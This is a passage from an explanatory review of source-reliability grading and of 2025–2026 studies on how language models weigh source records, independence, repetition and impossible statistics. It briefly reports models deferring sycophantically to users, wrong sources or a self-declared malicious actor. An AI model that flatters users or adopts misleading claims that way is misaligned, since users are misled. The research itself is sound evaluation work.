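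The form also mixes directness with corroboration. A first-hand account gets an A whether or not anyone else supports it, and only second-hand information can get a B for being corroborated. In the factory example, a worker's report that the gates are locked would get an A both before and after a second worker confirmed it, so a user could not tell from the grade whether the report had been confirmed.

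### The dispute over a common code

In *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, Irwin and Mandel (2019) raise the strongest objections to all fixed scales. They argue that current methods mask the subjectivity in evaluations instead of guiding it. An evaluator who picks a 2 has made a personal judgement, but the code makes it look like the result of a procedure. The concentration on B2 in the Army's field exercise fits this complaint, because a reader couldn't tell whether the officer had thought about the grade.

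Irwin and Mandel accept that some subjectivity will always remain. They want flexible guidelines suited to the context instead of one scale for every purpose. For example, they recommend that evaluators give a numerical probability that the information is accurate, that the people who collect information work with those who analyse it, and that evaluators revisit their judgements as new information arrives. Each would have helped with Curveball. If the analysts had met the German officers who handled him, the doubts might have emerged sooner, and regular review might have led to the removal of the major's report.

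A percentage is still a personal judgement, and an evaluator may choose 70% as carelessly as a rating of 2. Guidelines suited to each context also cannot easily give users a label that means the same thing everywhere.

The main argument for a short common code is that it makes reports easier to compare. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation that teaches the Admiralty Code, says the code was meant to standardise information so that the Admiralty could compare reports of the same observation that arrived weeks or months apart. A code also takes up little room in a message, and an analyst can sort a thousand reports by grade in seconds, which would be impossible if each assessment were a written paragraph.

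The captains in Samet's study largely agreed about which grades were better than others, which gives this argument some support. But comparing reports also requires the people who assign the grades to use them the same way, and Army officers often disagreed with their instructors about which number to assign. If one officer assigns a 2 where another would assign a 3, the order of reports sorted by grade partly reflects who graded them.

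The two approaches are compatible. An assistant could show a short code for quick comparison and let the user open a sentence explaining it. But most users might never open the explanation, as happened when researchers put the meanings of probability words behind a link.

### More than one evaluator

If evaluators differ, a service could ask several of them and combine their answers. The best evidence on this concerns finished reports, not individual sources. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes three ways services judge their analysis: whether it met professional standards, was accurate, or made a difference to a decision maker. None is perfect, but reviewers can apply professional standards before anyone knows how events turn out.

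American reviewers use the standards in Directive 203, which include describing the quality and credibility of sources. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* began to examine whether the directive can be used to assess the reasoning in reports. It used constrained problems, which contain all the information needed to solve them and so provide a standard for judging answers.

Marcoci and colleagues (2019) then tested how consistently people apply the standards. Raters received general training and a session to align their scoring, then assessed reports on hypothetical cases. Individual ratings were still unreliable, with a report's score depending heavily on who rated it, but the reliability of combined ratings was good to excellent. The researchers recommend using groups of at least three raters, and they expect real intelligence problems to be harder than these hypothetical cases.

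Averaging helps because one rater's harshness partly cancels another's leniency. Reliability here runs from 0, where scores reflect only the rater, to 1, where they reflect only the report. By the standard formula, if one rater has a reliability of 0.4, the average of three has 0.67 and the average of five has 0.77. (These figures are an illustration, not the study's results.)

The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If they share a mistake, averaging their ratings makes it more consistent but not smaller. Many American analysts believed the Iraqi trailers were for making biological weapons, so polling three of them would probably not have helped. An assistant that graded a source three times with the same model could have the same problem, because the three answers might agree for reasons unrelated to the source.

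## Tests of how language models weigh source quality

To grade sources usefully, an assistant must know a source's record, so that it can give the news agency a B and the forum writer an F. It must also check what the source says, so that it notices when a report dates the factory's closure to 31 June, which doesn't exist. Finally, it must change its answer when a source's record or content gives it reason to. Otherwise, a user who sees a B beside the agency's story will wrongly assume that the grade affected the answer. Researchers have recently tested these abilities separately, and models that have one often lack another.

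### Recognising the better source and siding with it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote 500 short fictional cases for *What Counts as Evidence?* and asked 13 models 48 questions about each. In one case, a trusted record shows which cabinet a binder was in at 10:00. Two observers then disagree about which of two cabinets it was in at 12:00. The case also describes eight earlier reports from each observer, all later checked. One observer was right in seven and the other in four.

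The models answered one question about which observer had been right more often and another about which cabinet the evidence better supported at 14:00. They answered these in separate conversations, so they couldn't carry a judgement from one to the other.

The researchers then swapped the two observers' records, left everything else alone and asked again. The history-swap effect is the resulting change, in percentage points, in how often the model chooses a given cabinet. A model that always sides with the observer who has the better record scores 100, and a model whose verdicts ignore the records scores 0. A similar measure gives the effect of independence, meaning whether the reports come from separate original observations or from one. These are the results for seven models on the 300 most tightly controlled cases:

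| Model | Names the better source | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 1 |

All seven models could identify the observer with the better record, but how often their verdicts followed that record ranged from never to always. Failure to notice the record doesn't explain the low scores. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the cases in which Qwen3.5-27B correctly identified the better source both before and after the swap, the effect was still under one point.

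The benchmark has no correct verdict for these disputes. On a question with two possible answers, a report from an observer who is right half the time provides no evidence, while a report from one who is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of 7. A reader who starts from an even chance should therefore always follow the observer with the better track record. But the 10:00 record already favours one cabinet, and in this test the later reports give only part of the binder's identifier. Someone who thinks binders rarely move could reasonably stick with the 10:00 record whoever the observers are. A score of 0 therefore doesn't prove bad judgement, but it does mean that showing a user the two observers' grades would not have helped explain the verdict.

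The Qwen models also ran without a reasoning step, while the commercial models ran on their providers' normal settings. This difference may explain some of the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol.

Naming the better of two observers' records is easier than grading each one. Qwen3.5-27B ranked unequal records correctly 99% of the time, but could say exactly how many times each observer had been right only 55% of the time. It never recognised when two records were equal. GPT-5.4 recognised equality in 83% of cases when both observers had been right four times out of eight, but in only 4% when both had been right seven times out of eight. An assistant that fails to recognise equal records might give different reliability grades to two equally good news agencies.

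GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded more to independence than to the sources' records. In that test, the records alone moved GPT-6 Sol's verdicts by 94 points, which left little room for any other effect, so it seemed to ignore independence. In a simpler test, GPT-6 Sol did respond to independence. Zhang and colleagues started with a single report, repeated it, had another messenger pass on the same report, and finally gave that messenger a report based on a separate observation. The last step moved GPT-5.4's verdicts by 75 points, GPT-6 Sol's by 42 and Claude Opus 4.7's by 27.

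Claude Opus 4.7 also moved by 17 points when the report was repeated and by 10 when another messenger passed it on. Neither step added evidence, but together they had as much effect as the separate observation. Repeating the report moved GPT-6 Sol by 23 points in the opposite direction.

The order of the reports also mattered, although order isn't evidence for either one. Qwen3.5-27B favoured whichever report came later in the prompt, by 44 points. An assistant built on that model might answer differently about the factory if the search engine listed the same pages in another order.

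When the researchers added a trusted record of where the binder was at 14:00, most of the larger models answered correctly at least 97% of the time. So these models could follow the cases well enough, and differed mainly in how they handled inconclusive evidence.

### Restating the record and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues next tried to make the records count for more. They gave three Qwen models all 500 cases again, each time adding some text just before the question. One version restated the facts about the sources in prose, and another arranged the same facts in a ledger. A third added a rule to the ledger, telling the model to consider each source's record, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events. The rule also said that repeats of the same evidence are not corroboration. It didn't say how much weight anything should get. The effect of swapping the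 records changed as follows for the two larger models:

| Text before the question | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 1 point | 5 points |
| Irrelevant text as long as the ledger | 0 | 1 |
| Facts restated in prose | 26 | 14 |
| Facts restated in a ledger | 25 | 18 |
| Ledger and weighting rule | 64 | 65 |

Restating facts already in the prompt made a clear difference, and the rule made a larger one. Putting the facts in a ledger instead of prose added little. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly responded to the records in any version, although the rule increased its response to separate observations from 36 points to 58.

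An assistant could do something similar by listing what it knows about each source just before it answers. The experiment can't show whether this would make the answers more accurate, because the researchers measured only how often verdicts followed the records. They tried the changes only on Qwen models, which had the most room to improve.

### How much a stated record should count

A model can side with the better source and still trust it far too much or too little. Several experiments test this by stating a source's accuracy as a percentage. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) used multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 could answer correctly, and added a source that backed a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. *When Models Defer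 to Wrong Answers* (2026) found more variation between models when sources were described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The Claude and Gemma models it tested responded to the stated accuracy, especially at 90%, while its GPT model was fairly stable and its Qwen model followed all three sources at similar rates.

Neither experiment says how much the number should have mattered. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, worked this out for questions with four options. Suppose a source picks the right option with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. The likelihood ratio for the option it names is then:

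3*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)

A source with 95% accuracy has a ratio of 57. At 25% the source is guessing, so the ratio is 1. At 5% the ratio is about one sixth, so an option becomes less likely when the source names it. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should therefore multiply the odds of the named option by about 360. In the experiment, it multiplied them by about 4 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5 for Gemma 4 E2B. These figures are averages over questions, calculated on the log-odds scale.

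Both models also moved towards the named option when the prompt said that the source was never right, even though such a source, like the consistent liar, is evidence against whatever it says. They did move away from an option when the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was *not* that option. But when "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" suggested an option, its odds still rose by about half.

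Guo and colleagues tested very small models because each question needed hundreds of runs. The size of the error may be different in larger models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude.

The larger models in Shapira's experiment have a different problem, which is that they resist suggestions from reliable sources as well as from users. In one comparison, the model had first answered half the questions wrongly, and for those the prompt suggested the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. It adopted a suggestion from a reliable source, such as a textbook or an expert, only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Instructions not to defer to users also made models less willing to accept reliable sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87). A model that is confident of its answer has some reason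 to resist a textbook, but a developer who trains an assistant not to give in to its users could end up with one that also ignores A-grade sources.

A source's report should also lose influence when better evidence arrives. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) told six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters that a source that had been right 95% or 55% of the time had estimated a coin's chance of landing heads, then showed them sixteen tosses. Only Qwen3-32B both discounted the less accurate source from the start and dropped either source's estimate when the tosses contradicted it.

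The same work suggests that reasoning in writing helps. Models asked for an immediate answer often gave 64 earlier tosses much more or less weight than they deserved. Three Qwen models that first reasoned in writing counted the tosses and weighted them as if there were 58 to 67. One was Qwen3.8-27B, the model whose verdicts did not depend on the observers' records. Coin tosses are easier to count than a news agency's past stories, but the result fits what happened when Zhang and colleagues restated the facts.

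### Ratings of real news sites

In all these tests the prompt supplied the source's record. An assistant that searches the web usually has to know that record already or look it up. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) showed three models the home-page text of 2,302 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, all now old. They agreed with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They agreed with it less often on sites it rated reliable, and GPT-4o mini called a third of those unreliable.

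The models had the most trouble with sites of medium credibility. Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating service, sorts sites into high, medium and low credibility, and the models agreed with it on more than 90% of the high and low sites. Of the medium sites, GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable and Llama 66%, while Gemini split them about evenly. The models could only answer "reliable" or "unreliable", so they had no good way to describe a medium site. But a letter grade is most useful for these sites, since few users need help telling a national news agency from a conspiracy site.

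All three models were also more likely to misjudge a reliable site if it leaned right. Their explanations for low ratings often included words such as "sensationalism", so they may have rated sites on tone, when an evaluator would look at a site's record. NewsGuard's criteria include how a site handles corrections, which the site's home page may not show.

*Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which tests how models treat news brands, warns that Media Bias/Fact Check's professional ratings are contested and centred on the English-speaking world. A model's agreement with these ratings is therefore weak evidence that it could grade, say, a regional newspaper in Indonesia.

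Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's knowledge of a news site affects its answer. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans held some opinion in 1973. They then told each model that a named news site had given a figure, and asked for its answer again. The figure was the correct answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sites were real, and each had a reliability score based on several existing sets of ratings.

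The size of the models' revisions was almost uncorrelated with the site's reliability (0.03) and slightly more correlated with its popularity (0.07). Newer and larger models were better at moving towards correct figures and away from wrong ones, but no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones.

When the researchers asked the models to rate each site before revising, the ratings were only moderately accurate: their correlation with the professional scores was 0.41. Rating the site first also made the revisions depend more on reliability. The revisions' correlation with the professional scores rose to 0.09, and their correlation with the models' own ratings was 0.46, so the revisions only partly reflected those ratings.

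The task may make models look worse than they are. In nearly half of all trials the model kept its answer, often because it was already right, and no site should persuade a model to abandon a correct answer. Most of the figures were also wrong by a factor of two or three, so a careful reader may doubt that a good newspaper published them. Ashkinaze and colleagues got similar results from two models when they reworded the claim to say that a web search had confirmed it.

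Site names seem to matter more when a question has no correct answer. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models, especially large ones, strongly prefer some real sources over others, and that these preferences predictably affect their choices in subjective tasks. Tests of corroboration show that repetition can overturn such preferences. The preferences were strongly correlated across models, so a developer who asked three companies' models to grade a newspaper would not get three independent opinions.

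### Statistics that cannot be right

A source with a good record can still publish a figure that is obviously wrong. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models notice such errors. The researchers wrote workplace chats in which four sources discuss a number, such as the share of customers a company will keep. In the key comparison, an analyst disagrees with the other three, and the model has to give its own estimate. Depending on the version, the analyst gave only a number, added a sensible method, or added a method and statistics that were either valid or impossible.

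One impossible statistic was a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide, based on 2,400 customers. A sample of that size would give an interval about 3.5 points wide. The other two scenarios, about advertising returns and disease prevalence, had errors that were harder to see.

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with the Source Preference Index:

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

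The index is 0 if the model adopts the others' figure and 1 if it adopts the analyst's. In one chat, the others put retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's narrow interval suspicious, then estimated retention at 52% to 55%, which gives an index between 0.82 and 0.91.

When the six models reviewed the analyst's claim on its own, they named the exact flaw in the customer figures at least 95% of the time. They also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so the researchers counted only correct descriptions of the flaw. Five models caught the flaw in the disease figures at least 75% of the time, and GPT-5.4 caught it 20% of the time. The advertising flaw was too hard for nearly all of them.

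In the chats, valid statistics increased the analyst's influence beyond what the method alone achieved. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase. They should have produced no increase, and arguably a decrease, since a made-up interval is a reason to doubt the rest of the message.

The 74% combines very different scenarios. The study also measured the analyst's share of all the sources' influence on the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5, that share in the customer scenario was 60% with no statistics, 72% with valid ones and 60% with impossible ones, so the impossible interval gave the analyst no more influence than having no statistics. In the disease scenario, the shares were 74%, 75% and 84%. The impossible figure therefore gave the analyst more influence than a valid one did, even though the same model had caught the flaw in 96% of its reviews. This is much stronger evidence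 than the advertising scenario that a model can catch a flaw when reviewing a source but fail to discount the source when making an estimate, because models mostly couldn't detect the advertising error.

Even models that questioned a statistic often relied on it. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the customer interval in 24% of its written reasoning but still endorsed the analyst in 77% of those cases. Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap in logic problems. Some models correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it, then adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem.

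### Why warnings also reduced trust in valid evidence

Pradhan and Goley tried three warnings. Telling the models to think critically did almost nothing. Telling them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent reduced the influence of impossible statistics for several models, but Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and OLMo 3.1 Think trusted valid statistics less by about the same amount. The last warning was a checklist of the exact errors to look for, which no developer could write without knowing them in advance. With it, the index changed as follows when the analyst was alone:

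| Model | Impossible: no warning | Impossible: checklist | Valid: no warning | Valid: checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The researchers conclude that warnings make models sceptical of valid and impossible statistics alike, because no model lost trust in only the impossible ones. That is fair for the more realistic warning but too harsh on the checklist, which widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics in all six models. For GPT-5.4, the checklist halved the influence of the impossible statistics and barely changed that of the valid ones.

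Trust probably fell because a warning makes a model more critical without making it do the calculation. In their reviews, the models criticized every claim, valid or not, which fits this explanation. Measurements of internal activity in Qwen and OLMo also fit it. A simple classifier could usually tell from this activity whether a claim's statistics were valid when the claim appeared alone, but it did no better than chance when the claim appeared among four sources. The information might still have been there in a form the classifier couldn't detect.

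An assistant could check each source in a separate step, before it reads the others. The check would have to determine what material the model uses for its answer, for instance by removing an impossible statistic. If the assistant only adds a note that the figure looks doubtful, the model may still use it, as it did with figures it had itself judged doubtful.

### Answers that hide a disagreement

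An assistant that can't decide which source to believe can at least report that the sources disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how often answers fail to do this. The method splits an answer into separate claims, and a language model compares each claim with every document the answer relied on. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. On 2,293 test examples, the method correctly identified whether there was a conflict 93% of the time.

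In the factory search, "the factory has closed" would be a conflicted claim, because four pages support it and the forum post contradicts it. "A news agency reports the closure, but a forum user denies it" would not be conflicted, because every page supports part of it and the method accepts partial support. Acknowledging the dispute can therefore improve an answer's score.

The researchers gave models 100 contentious questions along with web pages that disagreed. Between 51% (GPT-5.4-Mini) and 54% (Qwen3-32B) of the claims in the answers were conflicted. Asking for a balanced answer reduced the share by only one or two percentage points, and a stronger request made Qwen slightly worse. The method examined claims one at a time, so it may have missed caveats in the next sentence.

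The score does not account for source quality or copying. It also gives the share of documents that contradict a claim, which is one in five in the factory search but would be one in two without the three reprints. To use the score for corroboration labels, a developer would first have to group the pages by evidence root.

### What the invented cases leave untested

The fictional cases give models information that the web rarely provides, such as how often an observer was right (seven times out of eight) and which original observation each message came from. A model that uses this information well may still be unable to find it for a real news agency, or may accept a false account of where a story came from.

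They also force a choice between two cabinets or ask for a single number. A real assistant can say that the evidence is unclear, run another search or tell the user to phone the factory. A model whose choice doesn't reflect a source's record might still mention that record in a longer answer, which the forced choice wouldn't show.

The largest gap is that even the tests with real news sites did not check whether reports from sites a model rates highly turn out to be true more often than reports from sites it rates poorly. The tests either compared models' ratings with people's ratings or attributed invented figures to the sites. Researchers could test accuracy by having an assistant grade several hundred old news reports of factory closures, without showing it what happened next, and then comparing its grades with company filings.

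## Tests of whether language models can tell corroboration from repetition

To decide whether the news agency's story deserves a 1 under the British wording, an assistant would have to count original sources of evidence instead of pages.

Researchers test whether a model can tell corroboration from repetition by adding copies of a report and checking whether the model's answer changes. The copies shouldn't affect the answer, but in most of the experiments below they changed it a great deal. Some models stopped counting copies as extra evidence when the prompt identified them as copies.

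### Repetition from a weak source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's date of birth. The 7,440 pairs described invented people, places and products, so the models couldn't know the answers from their training. The researchers first measured how likely each model was to choose each answer when neither table had a source. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured the change.

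The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals (social media users and people identified only by name). Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

Repetition overturned this order. The researchers set a government agency against social media users and presented the users' answer in three ways:

| How the social media answer appeared | Average change in the models' preference |
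|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own table | 34 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30 points |
| Two users, named above a single table | 6 points |

Every model ended up favouring the social media answer whenever the table appeared twice. The same user repeating a table adds no evidence, yet it had almost as much effect as a second user posting it. Naming two users above a single table had little effect, so the models were mainly responding to repeated text.

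An assistant that passes the agency's story to its model four times, once for each site, is using the riskier layout. Printing the story once under the names of all four sites would probably help. But that layout could also hide real confirmation. If two users had each visited the factory, the model might give their agreement little weight because both names appeared above a single text.

Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original order of sources.

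Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to give the same answers when a table was repeated as the original gave without the repetition. They combined this with a prompt to consider credibility. In comparisons between a government source and a table with no source, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training examples used only newspapers and named people as sources, so the improvement carried over to other kinds of source.

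The training taught the model to ignore repeats, but none of the examples rewarded it for giving more weight to an independent second source. A model must do both to label corroboration correctly. After training, the model treated two users with separate tables more like two users named above one table, so it may also have become less responsive to real confirmation.

### The same words in one record or four

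An assistant can mistake one source for several, or several for one. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu and colleagues measured the effect of both mistakes on four small models. They took 160 words from a document that supported one answer to a yes-or-no question and presented them, in the same order, either as one record or as four records of 40 words.

Splitting the document raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. Merging 40 words from each of four separate sources into one record lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points.

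Using four records instead of one also adds three headings and makes the prompt slightly longer, which might itself affect the answer. The researchers ran a control in which every prompt had six records with the same headings. They either put all 160 words in one record and left three others empty, or put 40 words in each of the four. They added blank space to make both prompts exactly the same length.

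The effect was still positive in all 16 comparisons, and clearly above zero in 12, but it shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points. On average, the effect of splitting fell from 22 points to 5, and the effect of merging from 24 to 6. Most of the original effect therefore seems to have come from the extra headings and length. The control may understate the effect of the grouping itself, because an empty record labelled as supporting one side might still influence the model. Search results normally come with a heading for each page, so the larger figures may be closer to the effect on a real assistant.

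Liu and colleagues also compared copies directly with additional sources. The models started with one report for an answer and two against it. The researchers then added either three copies of the supporting report or three supporting reports from other websites. On 138 questions with real web pages, the share of trials in which each model chose the supported answer rose as follows:

| Model | Three copies added | Three other sources added |
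|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32 points | 41 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 34 | 42 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 37 | 53 |

Copies had about 70% to 96% of the effect of other sources, though they should have had no effect. The other sources had different web domains and different text but could still have shared an origin, so it isn't clear how large the gap between the two effects should have been, but it should certainly have been larger than one point.

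### When copies have little effect

Paraphrases of one document can sway language models more than separate documents do. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with 15,058 web documents. In one experiment, four models saw up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answer. Distinct documents changed 63% to 68% of the answers, depending on the model, while paraphrases of a single document changed 70% to 77%.

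Naphade used about 200 questions for this comparison, so the gap for any one model is uncertain, but paraphrases did better in all four models. The paraphrases may have had an unfair advantage because GPT-4o wrote them, and its prose may be clearer than text taken from web pages.

Answers that changed did so after fewer distinct documents (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2). Paraphrases had less effect when the model had already seen one document on each side, although in smaller models they sometimes still outweighed distinct documents. That weaker effect is a reason for an assistant to search for evidence against a claim before collecting more support for it.

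Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, seem to contradict these results. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents returned by a search.) They asked four open-weight models 1,900 questions about fictional events. With one document, Llama 3.1 8B answered 73% correctly. It scored 72% with either five copies or five paraphrases of that document, and 88% with five documents of different kinds, such as a news story, a blog and an encyclopedia entry.

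The results differ mostly because the tasks differed. Every document in Ross's experiment supported the right answer, so there was no competing answer for the copies to outweigh. In Schuster's and Naphade's experiments, the copies conflicted with another source or with the model's own initial answer. Reprints may therefore have no effect on an assistant's answer to an undisputed question, but they could decide a dispute such as the one between the news agency and the forum user.

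The gain from varied documents doesn't show that the models recognised independent confirmation either, because each added document also gives a model another chance to find a clear statement of the fact. The gain remained when Ross and colleagues removed documents that contained the answer's exact wording, but some documents were still easier to use than others. Across the models, a single encyclopedia entry led to a correct answer 80% of the time, compared with 53% for a single social media post. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026), which studies the same design choice, describes it as unclear whether more varied search results help or harm in general.

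### Telling a model where reports came from

If models miscount because they don't know which reports are copies, labelling the copies should help. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested this with 80 false claims about invented people. Four models saw reports of each claim from invented outlets and judged it true or false. Some prompts added a note that all the reports were versions of one story. The table shows the share of claims each model judged true.

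| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with note | Three rewordings | Three rewordings, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| Phi-4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the note too strongly. Its figure fell to zero, when it should have returned to 64%, the figure for one report. The forced choice may partly explain this. When the researchers allowed "unsure", the model gave that answer for every claim with a note and for 89% of claims with one report.

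Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, which suggests that it was counting outlet names. Yet in Schuster's experiment, repetition by a single user swayed the same model, along with others. A developer can't assume that a model will behave the same way in different formats.

A model can also identify two papers as coming from the same trial and still count them as independent evidence. One medical trial often produces several papers, which can look like separate studies. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 which of two later papers came from a different trial than the original paper. It answered correctly ten times out of ten in each of three cases. When they asked it in separate conversations to weigh the evidence for a claim, it counted the later paper from the original trial as independent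 corroboration five times out of five.

In two further cases, Krishna and colleagues gave the model trial identifiers and told it to combine reports by trial. This reduced the error rate from four out of five to zero, and the model still credited the separate trial. Five cases is a small sample, and repeated answers to one prompt mainly show that the model was consistent. But the fix is simple and addresses the step where the model failed.

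Smaller models may need a program to count original sources for them. Liu and colleagues gave three such models a map showing where each record came from and asked whether two records shared an original source. The models were right 50% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers replaced the map with the number of original sources on each side, two against one, the models picked the side with more sources 75% to 100% of the time.

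Telling a model to count each source once can make it underweight a source's reports when their errors are independent. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four recent models problems in which two sources each made three reports about a yes-or-no fact. Each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how much one source's reports shared errors, and put the exact figures in the prompt. Three agreeing reports from one source should raise the probability from 50% to 65% if they are copies, but to 86% if their errors are independent.

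When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without the instruction. With it, they counted only one report per source and became less accurate. Claude Haiku 5.5 also became less accurate when the errors were independent, but the instruction helped it when the reports were copies. So counting one report per source suits the three reprints of the agency's story, but it would discard useful evidence if one agency had sent reporters to the factory on three separate days.

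### Splitting claims and tracing pages

These results suggest that an assistant should work out which pages share a root before its model weighs them. A procedure could have five steps:

1. Split the draft answer into separate claims.
2. Trace each page's version of a claim to its origin.
3. Group the pages that share a root.
4. Look for evidence against the claim.
5. Write the label.

The assistant needs to split the answer into claims because one page can draw on different original sources for different claims. None of these studies measured how often models make mistakes when splitting answers. The closest figure comes from *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), which uses human checks of 131,087 sentences from AI answers. Errors appeared in 1.9% of the sentences a model had copied from a document and 12.2% of those it had written itself. Keeping a page's own wording for each claim is therefore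 safer than letting the model restate it.

The error rate for tracing news stories to their origin hasn't been measured either. An assistant could use bylines, agency credits, links and publication times. Metales and colleagues found that the earliest article in a chain of copies most often appeared on a news agency's site or on a client's site carrying agency material, so an early agency story is a reasonable first guess. But an assistant can't always identify the origin from text alone, and publishers may not disclose where their material came from, as happened with the French statement about Niger.

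Each further link probably makes tracing harder. *LINEAGE* (2026) tests how well search methods find the earlier scientific papers that a given paper's experiments build on. The methods generally found fewer of the right papers as the distance grew from one link to seven. News articles may be even harder to trace, because they have no equivalent of the registration numbers that Krishna and colleagues used to match papers to trials.

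### Grouping syndicated, coordinated and machine-written pages

News syndication is the easiest kind of copying to detect. Metales and colleagues compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 by looking for shared runs of five words. They linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share was probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection, so many near-copies were missing from it.

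Of 150 linked pairs checked, 52 were agency copy, 40 were articles shared between papers in the same media group, 22 were other syndication, 8 were press releases and one was a republished article. The other 27 were linked by mistake because they shared boilerplate such as login notices. Removing common boilerplate raised the share of correct links from 82% to 97%.

The software also found 92% of reprints that the researchers had edited the way newspapers edit agency stories, by removing credits and cutting the ending. But it found none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded. A website that automatically rewords the agency's story would therefore look like a new source.

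Checking names helps detect such rewrites. A reworded story usually contains the same people, places and organisations as the original, while an independent report tends to name new ones. Given one machine rewrite and one independent report, a score based on new names ranked them correctly 98% to 99% of the time. But it recognised only 17% of articles that human journalists had derived from the same source. Newsrooms often add a quotation or background to an agency story, which adds new names but no evidence for the main claim.

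Metales and colleagues then tried both methods on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims, and showed the judging model only one report from each group. Before this change, Phi-4 had accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. That share fell to 9% when the false reports were copies, 14% when they were rewrites, and 34% when the rewrites also contained invented details. The change also led Phi-4 to accept 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims, and Llama 3.2 to accept 10 points fewer.

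Coordinated campaigns don't have to copy any text. Liu and colleagues wrote sets of four short product texts in different genres, all based on one invented marketing brief. Software that compares meaning correctly grouped all 96 sets and kept another 96 sets of independent texts apart, while software that compares exact wording grouped none of the coordinated sets. The researchers call this only a sanity check because they built the texts from templates.

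Spreading the campaign material over four records instead of one increased its influence by 10 to 27 points in three models, but reduced it by 4 in Mistral-7B. Metales and colleagues consider collusion an unsolved problem when outlets agree on a false claim without copying each other. Counting authors would have shown that Curveball's hundred reports came from one source, but people running a campaign can invent many authors.

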